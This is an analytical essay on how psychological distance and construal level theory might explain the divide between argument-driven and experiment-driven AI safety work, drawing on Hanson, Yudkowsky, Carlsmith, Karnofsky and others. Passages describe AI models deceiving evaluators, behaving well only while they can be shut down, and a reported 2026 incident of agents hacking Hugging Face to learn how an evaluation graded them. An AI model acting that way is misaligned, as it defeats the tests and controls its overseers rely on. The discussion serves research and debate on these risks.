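# Psychological distance and the split between speculative and empirical AI safety reasoning

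## Psychological distance and the dispute over evidence in AI safety

Construal level theory, a theory in social psychology, holds that people think more abstractly about things that feel more distant from their immediate experience. The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope began to develop it in the late 1990s. Since 2008, writers on artificial intelligence have used it to explain a disagreement in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Some people in the field draw conclusions from general arguments about systems that nobody has built yet, while others trust only experiments on existing systems. On this explanation, those who argue in general terms do so because the subject feels distant, as anyone would, and they are prone to the mistakes that come with thinking abstractly.

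That explanation combines several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false. The theory has replicated poorly and may be wrong. Writers on AI risk may still make the mistakes it predicts, but for some other reason. A method that makes people better forecasters may also work regardless of what caused their errors.

### Distance and abstraction

Psychological distance is how far something feels from oneself in the here and now. In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), Trope and Liberman distinguish distance in time, space, social relation and likelihood (which they call hypotheticality). Ohio State University's *A Brief Introduction to Construal Level Theory* describes the same four dimensions as when, where, to whom and whether an event happens. A flood that might strike strangers on another continent in fifty years is more distant in all four ways than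 one that will hit one's own street next week.

Construal level is how abstractly or concretely a person thinks of something, with high meaning abstract and low meaning concrete. The distinction between abstract and concrete covers three differences. The first is between why something is done and how. Trope and Liberman (2003), in *Temporal Construal*, give the example of a researcher running a study, who can think of the work as advancing science or as typing in this morning's data. The second is between a whole and its parts, since people who think abstractly sort things into fewer, broader categories than people who think concretely. The third is between core and incidental features. A feature is core if changing it changes what the event means, and incidental if changing it hardly affects that meaning.

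A friend's wedding, an example from *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025), shows how thinking becomes more concrete as an event approaches. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and of celebrating the couple's love, which is the reason for going. The guest sees the wedding as a single event whose core is that two people marry. A month ahead, the guest books a room and starts to think of the wedding as a journey, a ceremony and a dinner. The day before, the guest wonders what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. The guest now thinks more about the hotel than the marriage, even though it would be the same wedding with a different hotel.

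Distance has this effect partly because, a year ahead, the guest does not know which hotel it will be and does not need to decide yet. Trope and Liberman think that people learn to associate distance with abstract thinking from many such cases and then overextend the association, so that they keep thinking abstractly about distant events even when they have the same information as they would about near ones. This overextension is the psychological claim, since missing information is enough to explain the guest's case.

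Psychologists call the influence of distance on abstraction the direct effect. The theory also predicts downstream effects, in which the change in abstraction alters what people predict, how they evaluate things and what they choose. The influence is also supposed to run in reverse, so that thinking about something abstractly makes it feel more distant.

The economist Robin Hanson, who later applied the theory to AI, calls concrete thinking about close things "near mode" and abstract thinking about distant things "far mode". Hanson's *Near-Far Summary* reduces the theory to the rule that near aspects of a thing bring other near aspects to mind, and far aspects bring other far ones. *Near/Far Thinking*, a wiki entry by Babcock, Nesov and Grognor, lists what is associated with each mode. The near list includes real local events, messy detail and safe, feasible acts, while the far list includes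 unlikely global events, core features, risk-taking and confident predictions. The lists don't separate the direct effects of distance from the downstream ones, though someone could accept that distant things look simpler and still doubt that they make people more confident.

### Arguing from principles and experimenting on systems

*More Is Different for AI*, published in January 2022 by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, gives one of the clearest descriptions of the split in AI safety. Steinhardt calls the two sides Engineering and Philosophy. Engineers begin with existing or past systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are small now and likely to grow. Philosophers begin with the limit of very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that no current system could act out, such as Nick Bostrom's machine that turns everything it can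 reach into paperclips.

The two sides can reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Both think that AI systems with the wrong objectives are a problem that will get worse, Steinhardt's engineers because of cases like Facebook's recommendation system and the philosophers because of the arguments in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They disagree about which problems will last. The philosophers see a self-driving car's failure on unfamiliar roads as a temporary fault that more data will fix, and they worry more about situations in which humans could not supply the right data even in principle. According to Steinhardt, committed engineers tend to find the philosophers confused and ungrounded, and committed philosophers tend to think most engineering work is irrelevant to long-term safety. Steinhardt started out mostly on the engineering side and came to think that each side underrates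 what the other has to offer.

A long-horizon argument here means an argument from general principles about the risks of AI systems that do not yet exist. Empirical safety work consists of experiments and measurements on existing systems. The dispute is over how much long-horizon arguments can establish without empirical work. In November 2025, the founders of the AI company Mechanize published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The founders ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier, weaker systems, and they do not find one in the book. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof.

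*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public debates about AI risk down into their premises, contains the same complaint that the arguments lack testable hypotheses. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, expects engineers to improve the guardrails step by step as AI develops. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable, gives the usual answer that an existential risk allows no second chance, so past mistakes that people recovered from are no guide. They disagree partly about AI and partly about what kind of evidence anyone could have in time.

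### Catastrophe and present harms

People often confuse this split with the one between those who worry most about catastrophe, up to human extinction, and those who do present-harms research, on damage that AI does today, such as discrimination, misinformation or job loss. The two groups are usually labelled "AI safety" and "AI ethics". *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural networks, called machines much smarter than people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Critics answer that attention, talent and money that go to speculative catastrophes do not go to the people whom AI is harming now. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls this the distraction argument.

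The two camps mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. But by their keyword measure, about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used terms from both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classed 95.4% of 3,555 papers as disengaged from the other side. This figure reflects silence much more than hostility, because a paper gets the lowest mark for engagement simply by never mentioning the other field.

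AI safety research at the main conferences is overwhelmingly empirical, yet it rarely discusses present harms. Worrying about catastrophe therefore need not mean arguing from principles. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and counted 2,182 as AI safety. Of these, 94% relied on automated metrics, and only 37 were mainly about alignment theory and the mathematics of idealised agents. Only 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. The ethics side also produces theory, including 313 papers on normative and philosophical foundations. Silva and Oduro's count understates the theory on the safety side because it covers only accepted conference papers, and much safety writing appears as preprints and blog posts.

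The confusion comes partly from the word "present", since an experiment on a present system need not be about a present harm. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a narrow conception of the field that covers only catastrophic harm from future systems. Even under this conception, work on today's models counts as AI safety if someone can show that it lowers the future risk. Steinhardt's engineers and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can show this.

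Evan Hubinger, an experimenter who worries about catastrophe, leads the alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. The team works with "model organisms". Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains that the name comes from biology, where fruit flies are model organisms, and that researchers deliberately bring out bad behaviour in a real model, in a toy setting, so that they can study it and try out remedies. In November 2025 Hubinger published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which grants that most current language models seem "pretty well aligned". Hubinger is worried about the models that come after them.

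Robin Hanson reasons mostly from economic theory and the long history of growth, with little use of laboratory work on neural networks, yet at least in 2019 he was not much alarmed about AI. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk. People would know more about the problem later, and resources spent now would not be available then. His view was about timing and did not rule out eventual danger, but he reached it by general reasoning, which shows that such reasoning does not always lead to alarm.

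### Why distance looked like an explanation

In 2008 advanced AI was distant in at least two of the theory's four senses. It was distant in time, since most people who thought about it put it decades away, and it was hypothetical, since nobody knew whether or how anyone would build it. Steinhardt describes the philosophers as open to "considering abstractions without knowing many details", which is close to a definition of high-level construal. The engineers, who focus on particular systems and particular failures, seem to think in near mode.

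Psychological distance may help explain the split, but the fit is looser than it seems. A superintelligence in the distant future was equally distant in time from everybody, so distance alone cannot explain why one researcher reasoned abstractly about AI and a colleague did not. Perhaps the subject felt nearer to some people than to others, or perhaps the two researchers had different subjects in mind, one a future machine and the other a program already running. Nobody had details about machines that did not exist, so even an unbiased person would have had to think about them in general terms. To show that distance itself had an effect, a study would have to hold information constant, which is easy in a laboratory experiment about weddings but very hard with the future of AI.

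Much of the psychological distance has disappeared as of late 2026. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to judge the full texts of more than 3,500 research papers. Silva and Oduro note that the leading developers now publish safety frameworks with thresholds for loss of control and for help with weapons. A system that permanently escapes human control is still hypothetical.

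### Measuring effects and forecasts

The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Suppose that people who imagine a distant event choose an abstract description 15 times out of 25 on average, people who imagine a near event choose it 13 times, and the standard deviation is 4. Then d = (15 − 13)/4 = 0.5. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random member of the first group has about a 64% chance of scoring above a random member of the second. The chance is 74% at d = 0.9 and 53% at d = 0.1, compared with 50% if the groups do not differ.

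Forecasters can take an inside view or an outside view. A couple who estimate the cost of their wedding by adding up the price of the hall, the food and the band are taking the inside view, which relies on the details of the case. If they ask how far their friends' weddings ran over budget, they are taking the outside view, which relies on how similar cases turned out. The outside view is difficult to apply to AI because it is hard to say which cases are similar. Someone who treats advanced AI as one more new technology will get a very different answer from someone who compares it to the arrival of a more intelligent species. The inside view also differs from near mode, since a forecaster can build a very detailed model of something a century away.

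Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely, about 80% come true. Calibration is a virtue, but it is easy to achieve without making useful forecasts. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated but of little help to someone choosing a day for a picnic.

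The Brier score also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% on an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.64. Saying 50% always scores 0.25. (Some researchers add up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles all of these numbers.)

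Forecasters cannot expect to gain by misreporting probabilities. If the true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. But the score barely distinguishes between small probabilities, a weakness that matters for catastrophes. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it does not happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001, even though the first thought the disaster ten times as likely.

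## Two claims about how distance distorts thinking about AI risk

Robin Hanson claims that distance makes people trust their theories about the future too much. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) argues in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that a distant danger feels unreal even to people who accept the case for it, so they worry too little until it is close. Both claims call for caution, because Hanson's suits those who think others exaggerate the risk and Carlsmith's suits those who think others neglect it.

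### Too much trust in theories

In late 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued, in a long series of blog posts, about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that a single machine would take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts. They agreed on much, including that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it at less than 1%, and he took Yudkowsky to put it at more than 10%.

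On 26 November, in the middle of this exchange, Hanson read a review of construal level theory that Liberman and Trope had just published in *Science*, and wrote "Abstract/Distant Future Bias". He reasoned that if far things bring other far things to mind, people will include them all in their picture of the future, whether or not they belong there. Hanson therefore expected people to be too confident about the distant future, and to rely on trends, theories and loose abstractions while neglecting detail, variation and feasibility. They would see history as heading towards a global conflict with a united, alien "them", and would back risky plans to win it. They would overlook a future of trillions of odd creatures, not so unlike us, who mostly get along in cultures too varied to predict. Halfway through the post Hanson asks, "Sound familiar?", though he does not name Yudkowsky.

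Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was trying to reverse stupidity, because a bias that leads people to expect nine things together does not show that all nine are false. If each still had an even and independent chance of being true after correcting for the bias, the chance that all nine are false would be 1 in 512. Yudkowsky proposed the weaker conclusion that people neglect futures in which at least one of the nine fails. Hanson answered that the bias seems to make people keep adding matching elements to a scenario however many it already has, though he granted that the review had no data directly on this point. His answer would explain why a frightening scenario has too many parts, but it gives no way to identify which parts to drop.

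Hanson also conceded that a bias towards a belief does not make the belief false, though he thought it should give people pause. Bayes' rule can illustrate how much. Suppose someone gives a story of AI conquest a 10% chance, then reads the full argument and finds it compelling. If the argument would seem compelling 90% of the time when the story is true and 30% of the time when it is false, the reader should move to 25%. But if far mode makes such arguments seem compelling 80% of the time even when they are false, the reader should move only to 11%. Learning about the bias removes nearly all the support that came from feeling convinced, but it gives no reason to go below 10%. Any evidence that does not depend on that feeling counts as much as before.

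Hanson expanded on this in "The Future Seems Shiny" (2010), one of his posts in the collection *Our Thinking*. Distant objects appear bluer and less detailed, so people imagine a future that is smooth, blue and cold. More relevant to AI risk, Hanson argues that people expect a few sharply distinct kinds of future creature, with little variation within each kind, and forget how hard it is for any large group to coordinate. A war between robots and humans then seems natural. He adds that people reason about the future by analogy, with broad concepts such as "intelligence", and treat tendencies as laws with rare exceptions.

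In a 2012 post, "We Add Near, Average Far", Hanson drew a further prediction from experiments on how people judge a bundle of good and mediocre items. People thinking in near mode add up the considerations, while people in far mode average them, so in far mode adding a weak argument to a strong one makes the whole case look worse. Hanson therefore guessed that futurists who repeat one clear idea would get the most attention, while those who use hundreds of clues, many of them weak, would be the most accurate.

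The complaint applies equally to reassuring and alarming forecasts. In the conversation with AI Impacts, Hanson said that people should not believe AI researchers who put human-level AI fifty years away, because people are overconfident about things that are abstract and far off. He added that researchers give different dates when asked instead, for example, when most people will lose their jobs.

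### Which abstractions to trust

On 3 December 2008 Hanson turned his diagnosis into a rule, "Test Near, Apply Far". He argued that because new theories and concepts are easy to invent, people should first test them on subjects they know well, and apply only those that pass to subjects they know little about. By this rule, someone who explains the great voids in the universe by a new kind of matter should find or make some of it nearby. When companies asked Hanson whether prediction markets could forecast distant topics, he said they could, but that anyone who doubted the method should test it on topics that yield many similar forecasts in a short time.

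Yudkowsky asked how well this rule would have worked when human intelligence arrived. An observer with only the concepts that had been proven useful before humans existed would have had little basis for judgment. Hanson granted that some such observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job.

The next day Yudkowsky added a more general objection that past data usually fit several abstractions equally well. For example, Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, might describe growth over calendar time, with investment in factories and research, or with the amount of thinking that human engineers put in. All three readings fit the record because the engineers have always thought at human speed. If the engineers were themselves programs running on the latest chips, the first reading would predict no change in pace and the third a sharp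 acceleration. The forecast therefore depends on which reading is used, and we cannot determine that by testing them on past data.

Hanson replied that his abstractions came from the economics of growth and of research policy, where hundreds of people had spent decades checking them against data, while Yudkowsky's were new and mostly his own. Yudkowsky then read Hanson's paper on economic growth with machine intelligence. Its model had machine workers getting cheaper over time but left out minds that think faster than humans, which was the point at issue. He asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add to a standard model before it no longer counted as vetted. Hanson said that economists use a single quantity for labour, which already covers the number of workers, their hours and the speed of their thought. Yudkowsky answered with the saying that nine women cannot have a baby in one month,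 meaning that more workers cannot always substitute for faster ones.

Yudkowsky's argument was stronger on this point. Hanson's rule needs a way to tell an old abstraction in a new setting from a new abstraction, and he did not give one. *Whence Your Abstractions?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) had raised the subject two weeks earlier, and Hanson had commented on it that everyone makes sense of new things with abstractions collected from old ones. That is true, but it applies equally to both of them. The rule still has some force as a matter of degree, since a concept that has not yet predicted anything deserves less trust than one that has.

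In a post of 18 November called "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky explained how far he would trust such reasoning. When each part of a problem is precisely predictable, as with a moon rocket, people can calculate an outcome nobody has seen before. When a case resembles many earlier ones, they do better with the outside view. When the underlying causes change, Yudkowsky thought both methods fail, and the best anyone can do is think through the causes and draw loose conclusions where the support strongly favors one side. He was willing to predict that progress would speed up, but not that its doubling time would halve.

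People can hold vague conclusions confidently. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if minds running a million times faster than humans made slower progress than human engineers. Hanson's forecast extended a pattern of about four jumps in growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) over some 600 million years. He gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the pattern would not continue roughly as it had. He was less confident than Yudkowsky, but extending a trend from four points across most of the history of animal life is still extreme far-mode reasoning. Since both men were thinking abstractly about a distant subject, distance cannot explain why they disagreed. Hanson himself traced their dispute to the kinds of abstraction that each relied on.

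In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson says his main criticism of AI risk discussions is a lack of vetting. He suggests trying abstract claims on examples and checking whether abstractions that should agree give the same answers, though he says there is no general method. Here he blames status more than distance, arguing that schools reward students for understanding and repeating abstractions, and much less for noticing when they break down. If he is right, educated people will also trust theories too much on near subjects.

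### Dangers that do not feel real

"The Future Seems Shiny" also briefly makes the opposite complaint. Hanson wrote that people have weaker feelings about distant things, so that in far mode "even human extinction may seem no big deal". Carlsmith argues the same point at length, in terms of the head and the gut, and his argument does not depend on construal level theory.

When Carlsmith first heard about AI risk, in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later took the argument seriously but could not picture what it described. When he asked a colleague how to imagine an AI killing everyone, the colleague said "whirling knives". At the time, Carlsmith took his lack of fear as a sign that the argument might be wrong. He now trusts that lack of fear less, partly because he kept having gut reactions to things he already expected. In April 2023, for instance, researchers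 put 25 AI agents into a simulated village, where the agents held a Valentine's Day party. Carlsmith felt more inclined to believe that he lived in a simulation, although he had been nearly sure for a year that somebody would build such a thing. He also quotes the line "Abstraction is a thing about your mind, and not the world" from the researcher Katja Grace, who compares AI risk to the Second World War as seen from 1935.

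The argument from probability relies on the rule that a person's probability for an event today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each. Suppose someone thinks that, after seeing the next great advance in AI, they are equally likely to put the chance of catastrophe at 60% or 20%. They should put it at 40% today, since 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. If they say 20% today, they are in effect waiting to be persuaded by evidence they already expect.

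Carlsmith's own example uses GPT-6, which in 2023 was a hypothetical model. Someone thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not, which makes 42% overall. But from a distance the frightening case does not feel frightening, so they write down 20% for it instead of 50%, and their total comes to 18%. This mistake could cost money. Believing that they would be at 20% in the frightening case, they would agree to sell for $30, in that case only, a ticket that pays $100 if doom comes. When the case arrives and they find themselves at 50%, they have to hand over for $30 a ticket that they now value at $50. (Carlsmith sets aside the difficulty of collecting on a bet about doom.)

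The rule fixes the average of a person's possible future opinions, so they can still expect to move in a particular direction. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election can expect the newspaper to make them surer, because that small, likely rise is balanced by a large, unlikely fall. But the rule limits how much anyone can expect their worry to grow. If a person at 1% thought there was a 60% chance of later reaching 2% or more, the average of their future opinions would be at least 1.2%, which contradicts their current 1%. By the same reasoning, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million and later called even that too generous. Someone who holds that number should give less than one chance in 50,000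 to ever reaching 1%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% certain of doom should think it no more than 1% likely that they will ever drop to 99%.

Carlsmith counts himself among those who got this wrong. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these estimates implied that if he were faced with machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. When he thought about that situation, he expected to be much more frightened than this confidence implied. He soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

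But growing worry is not always a mistake. Suppose a traveller on a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and knows that if there is no waterfall, there will be a sign at one mile. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill, so the traveller's risk of death is 8%. There is an 80% chance that no sign will appear and the risk will rise to 10%, so the rise is both predictable and correct. A person who expects advanced AI, and thinks it will probably be safe, may likewise become more worried as it approaches. But the traveller's risk rises by only two percentage points, so a traveller who sees no sign and raises the estimate to 50% must have learned something else or misjudged the risk before.

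All of this assumes that the later, closer view is better, which isn't always true. People who are afraid of flying know that they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith says that whether to trust the later view is a judgment call. He trusts his future self because he will have more data by then, and he would do so even if he ended up less afraid of AI.

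Hanson also expects people to become more afraid as AI gets closer but, unlike Carlsmith, doubts that the fear is accurate. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, from April 2023, he reports from four decades among futurists that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone shows it to them in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. They usually calm themselves by dismissing it as science fiction, and he argues that ChatGPT made this harder. Hanson thinks that people who saw past changes coming would have voted against most of them, including changes that turned out well, so he considers it dangerous when people see the future clearly. Psychology can't settle his disagreement with Carlsmith, because whether the fear is accurate depends on how dangerous AI is.

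### What each claim predicts

Near mode probably has errors of its own. In Hanson's 2008 post, people in near mode attend to whatever is in front of them, see much as uncertain, and act safely on what seems the most likely current situation. This suggests that empirical safety researchers will choose questions today's tools can answer over more important ones, and will read too much into the quirks of current models. In *Near-Far Summary*, Hanson calls far mode essential to human powers, though also "more deluded and hypocritical".

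| Expected error | In long-horizon arguments | In empirical safety work | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance makes people trust theories too much | Authors are more overconfident about distant systems than about next year's | Experimenters become overconfident when they forecast far beyond their data | The same people are equally well calibrated at both ranges, or underconfident at long range |
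| Distance hides detail and feasibility | Authors leave out costs, rivals and intermediate steps, and treat AIs as one group | Papers describe the experiment closely but its bearing on future systems only vaguely | Authors leave out only details that nobody could have known |
| Distance makes danger feel unreal | People who accept an argument give low probabilities or do little, then worry more when the systems they expected arrive | Experimenters worry more after a demonstration whose result they had predicted | Worry rises only after surprises, or falls as often as it rises |
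| Nearness makes people overrate what they can measure | Authors seize on a striking new result and forget the longer trend | Researchers study what has a metric, and expect findings on current models to hold for later ones more often than they do | Findings hold for later models as often as researchers expected |

The fairest test of these predictions compares the same people at two distances, because comparing philosophers with engineers would mix the effect of distance with differences in training, temperament and subject. A test of overconfidence should measure calibration as well as accuracy, because everyone is less accurate about the distant future.

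A rise in worry is especially hard to interpret. Carlsmith reports that his estimate varies from day to day, and Grace suggested to him that people can keep only some of the evidence in mind at once. A person may also have absorbed real evidence, such as the growing number of worried experts, without keeping track of it. To attribute the rise to distance, someone would need to have written down beforehand what they expected to see and how worried they would be when they saw it.

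### Explanations that fit every outcome

Hanson's and Carlsmith's claims could both be true. A person might be too confident in a theory of AI catastrophe and yet feel nothing about it, in which case the first error is in belief and the second is in emotion and action. But Carlsmith thinks the missing emotion also lowers people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe, as when 42% becomes 18%, while Hanson expects distance to make those estimates too high, at least for dramatic stories of conflict. Nobody has said which effect should be larger or by how much, so both high and low estimates can be attributed to distance.

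Hanson's posts have the same problem with trends. In "The Future Seems Shiny" he argues that people in far mode expect future trends to run with few deviations, but also that they readily accept theories on which today's trends will stop, such as the theory that natural resources will soon run out. Both extending a trend in AI progress and predicting a sudden break from it would then show the bias. In April 2023 he traced fear of AI to seeing the future in vivid detail, and in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023) he traced it partly to ignorance, with fears filling the gaps in what people know. These explanations can be reconciled, but only after the fact, since ChatGPT showed people vividly what machines can do while leaving them ignorant of what goals future machines would have.

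Critics have called near/far explanations just-so stories because they typically start from two opinions that people hold about a problem, then assign one to near mode and the other to far mode. A real test would state in advance what each mode implies about the problem, and only then look at what people think. The objection is fair for most of what Hanson wrote about the future, where he chose the labels after he knew the opinions. It applies less to the psychologists' work, because they set the distance themselves in experiments and can find that it makes no difference. Calderon and colleagues' study, in which many laboratories repeated four of the original tests, allowed for that result.

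By January 2009 Hanson thought the theory explained most of the biases he cared about. In "Disagreement Is Near-Far Bias", also in *Our Thinking*, he applied it to disagreement, arguing that people see their own opinions up close, as the product of arguments and evidence, and other people's from afar, as the product of stable traits such as background, interests or bias. People admit in the abstract that they have biases too, but they assume they have already allowed for them when they have done little to do so. Hanson's example is an educated person who argues for the value of education with someone uneducated. The educated person attributes the other's view to resentment, and does not seriously consider that their own might be self-congratulation.

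An engineer who dismisses an argument about superintelligence because its author is in far mode is making this mistake, and so is a philosopher who dismisses an experiment because the experimenter cannot see past current models. Hanson's 2008 post encourages the same mistake by offering a reason to discount a whole class of conclusions without examining the arguments for any of them. The near/far theory is also easy to fit to new results. In July 2010 Hanson reported four studies in which people who thought concretely about an issue took more account of a stranger's opinion, while people who thought abstractly relied on values they had stated earlier. He wrote that the data suggested a view of disagreement different from his own, but that view was also a near/far explanation.

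## The case for argument, the case for experiment, and other explanations of the split

People on both sides of the split can defend their methods without mentioning psychological distance. If their reasons are good, nobody needs a bias to explain why some researchers argue from principles and others run experiments.

### Why tests on weak systems may mislead

Nobody can study a dangerous AI system before it exists, and afterwards it may be too late to learn from mistakes. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) develops this point by contrasting AI with cars. Engineers can learn roughly how a car will perform on the road by crash-testing it, and if they miss a fault, the worst case is usually a handful of accidents and a recall. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wishes AI safety research were like that and gives four reasons why it isn't.

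Holden Karnofsky calls one obstacle to measuring AI safety the Lance Armstrong problem. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed clean while testers caught many of his rivals, but investigators later found that he had run an unusually sophisticated doping programme. If researchers change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving them less often, it may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught. Another obstacle, the King Lear problem, is that an AI that behaves well while humans can shut it down might stop once they can't, as Lear's daughters flattered him only until he had given them his kingdom. A clean test would require putting the AI in a position where humans couldn't shut it down.

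In 2022 Karnofsky also thought that existing models were too weak to deceive and manipulate people in the ways that worried him, so experimenting on them was like studying human medicine on lab mice. His last comparison was to first contact with extraterrestrials, because methods that work on AIs of roughly human ability might fail on far more capable ones. He still wanted more experiments, including deliberate attempts to train models to deceive. He expected the lab-mice problem to pass, but worried that by then companies would be moving too fast to use what they learned.

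The lab-mice problem has eased, because experimenters now have misbehaving systems to study. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how, in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. But a model that can do this is probably also better at recognising a test, which makes the Lance Armstrong problem worse.

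Thane Ruthenis's *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) is more radical. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as general as a human's. The classic worries concern agents that model the world and plan as people do but have different values, while experimenters study whatever current training methods produce. Because people call both "AI", they easily assume that findings about one apply to the other. Ruthenis compares this to studying gorilla neurology to learn how to win a moral argument with a human.

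When experimenters find no sign that language models secretly plot, Ruthenis accepts the finding and infers that language models are not general intelligences. On this view, the same limits keep the models safe and keep them from being revolutionary, and companies are working hard to remove those limits. Ruthenis imagines a researcher who correctly concludes that current models are safe, later fixes some limitation with a small design change, and forgets that the conclusion depended on that limitation. Steinhardt's series *More Is Different for AI* illustrates such a threshold with uranium. A little does nothing special, but enough of it, packed densely enough, starts a nuclear reaction.

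Commenters objected that the title claims too much, and Ruthenis partly conceded this. One argued that careful experiments could produce relevant data even if the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots proves little. The same commenter gave about a 15% chance that AI would be able to automate research while still doing all its serious planning in written reasoning that people could read. Others objected to the sharp line between AGI and everything else. A model as useful as a 2023 chatbot could have turned out to be as wilful as a chimpanzee, so the fact that it did not is some evidence about how much dangerous goal-seeking comes with a given level of ability.

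Ruthenis also predicted that developers could make language models a thousand times larger without their gaining agency, "as long as you keep the current training setup". The Hugging Face agents clearly had some agency. But by 2026 developers relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training rewards success. If that counts as a new setup, the incident does not contradict the prediction, and the developers did roughly what Ruthenis warned about. Nobody specified beforehand which changes would count, so the incident cannot show whether the prediction was wrong.

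### Ngo asks for advance predictions

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who takes the risk seriously, had argued with Yudkowsky about this kind of slack in a series of written conversations in 2021. Ngo wanted to know what Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence had successfully predicted. The theory centres on expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies how much it wants each outcome by how likely that outcome is, and spends its resources according to the result. Yudkowsky expects any AI that can solve many new problems to work roughly like this.

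Yudkowsky answered that the theory constantly makes predictions, but they are so obvious that people don't give it credit. For example, it predicts that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for a way around it. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Without evolution, animals would have no reason to enjoy reproducing more than rolling down hills, but a critic will call the prediction common sense.

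Ngo replied that any theory can be made to fit what everyone already knows. When a theory matched past data very well, people have often greatly overestimated how much the data supported it, and he thought that testing predictions was almost the only reliable protection. He also expected a deep theory to prove useful in unexpected places, as probability theory did with the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent measurements tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that by this standard he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, which seemed too easy to him.

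Yudkowsky then said there were only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans. In his view, people can reason about those two as carefully as possible, or they can profess modesty and rely on theories they haven't stated. Ngo thought this shortage of examples made it a bigger problem that nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about the two. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone lost in a forest, who has to guess which way is north and should then walk with less confidence than someone with a map.

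That is a reasonable way to act without a map, but Yudkowsky was very confident for someone in that position. When Ngo pressed him for the probability that some unforeseen development would save humanity, he put it below 10%, though he said this was largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one. The theory may also be more testable than he made it sound. A reader of the conversations later proposed testing it on bacteria, which need several resources such as energy and amino acids. If expected utility describes bacteria, they should trade one resource for another at consistent rates throughout the cell. The reader did not know whether they do.

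In a later conversation Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to find a test on which they would disagree. Ngo first asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky could not think of any predictions and said that under his model he would not expect to know. Ngo then proposed giving a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers with those of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook. He said a fair contest would have the person read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation and practise writing more of them.

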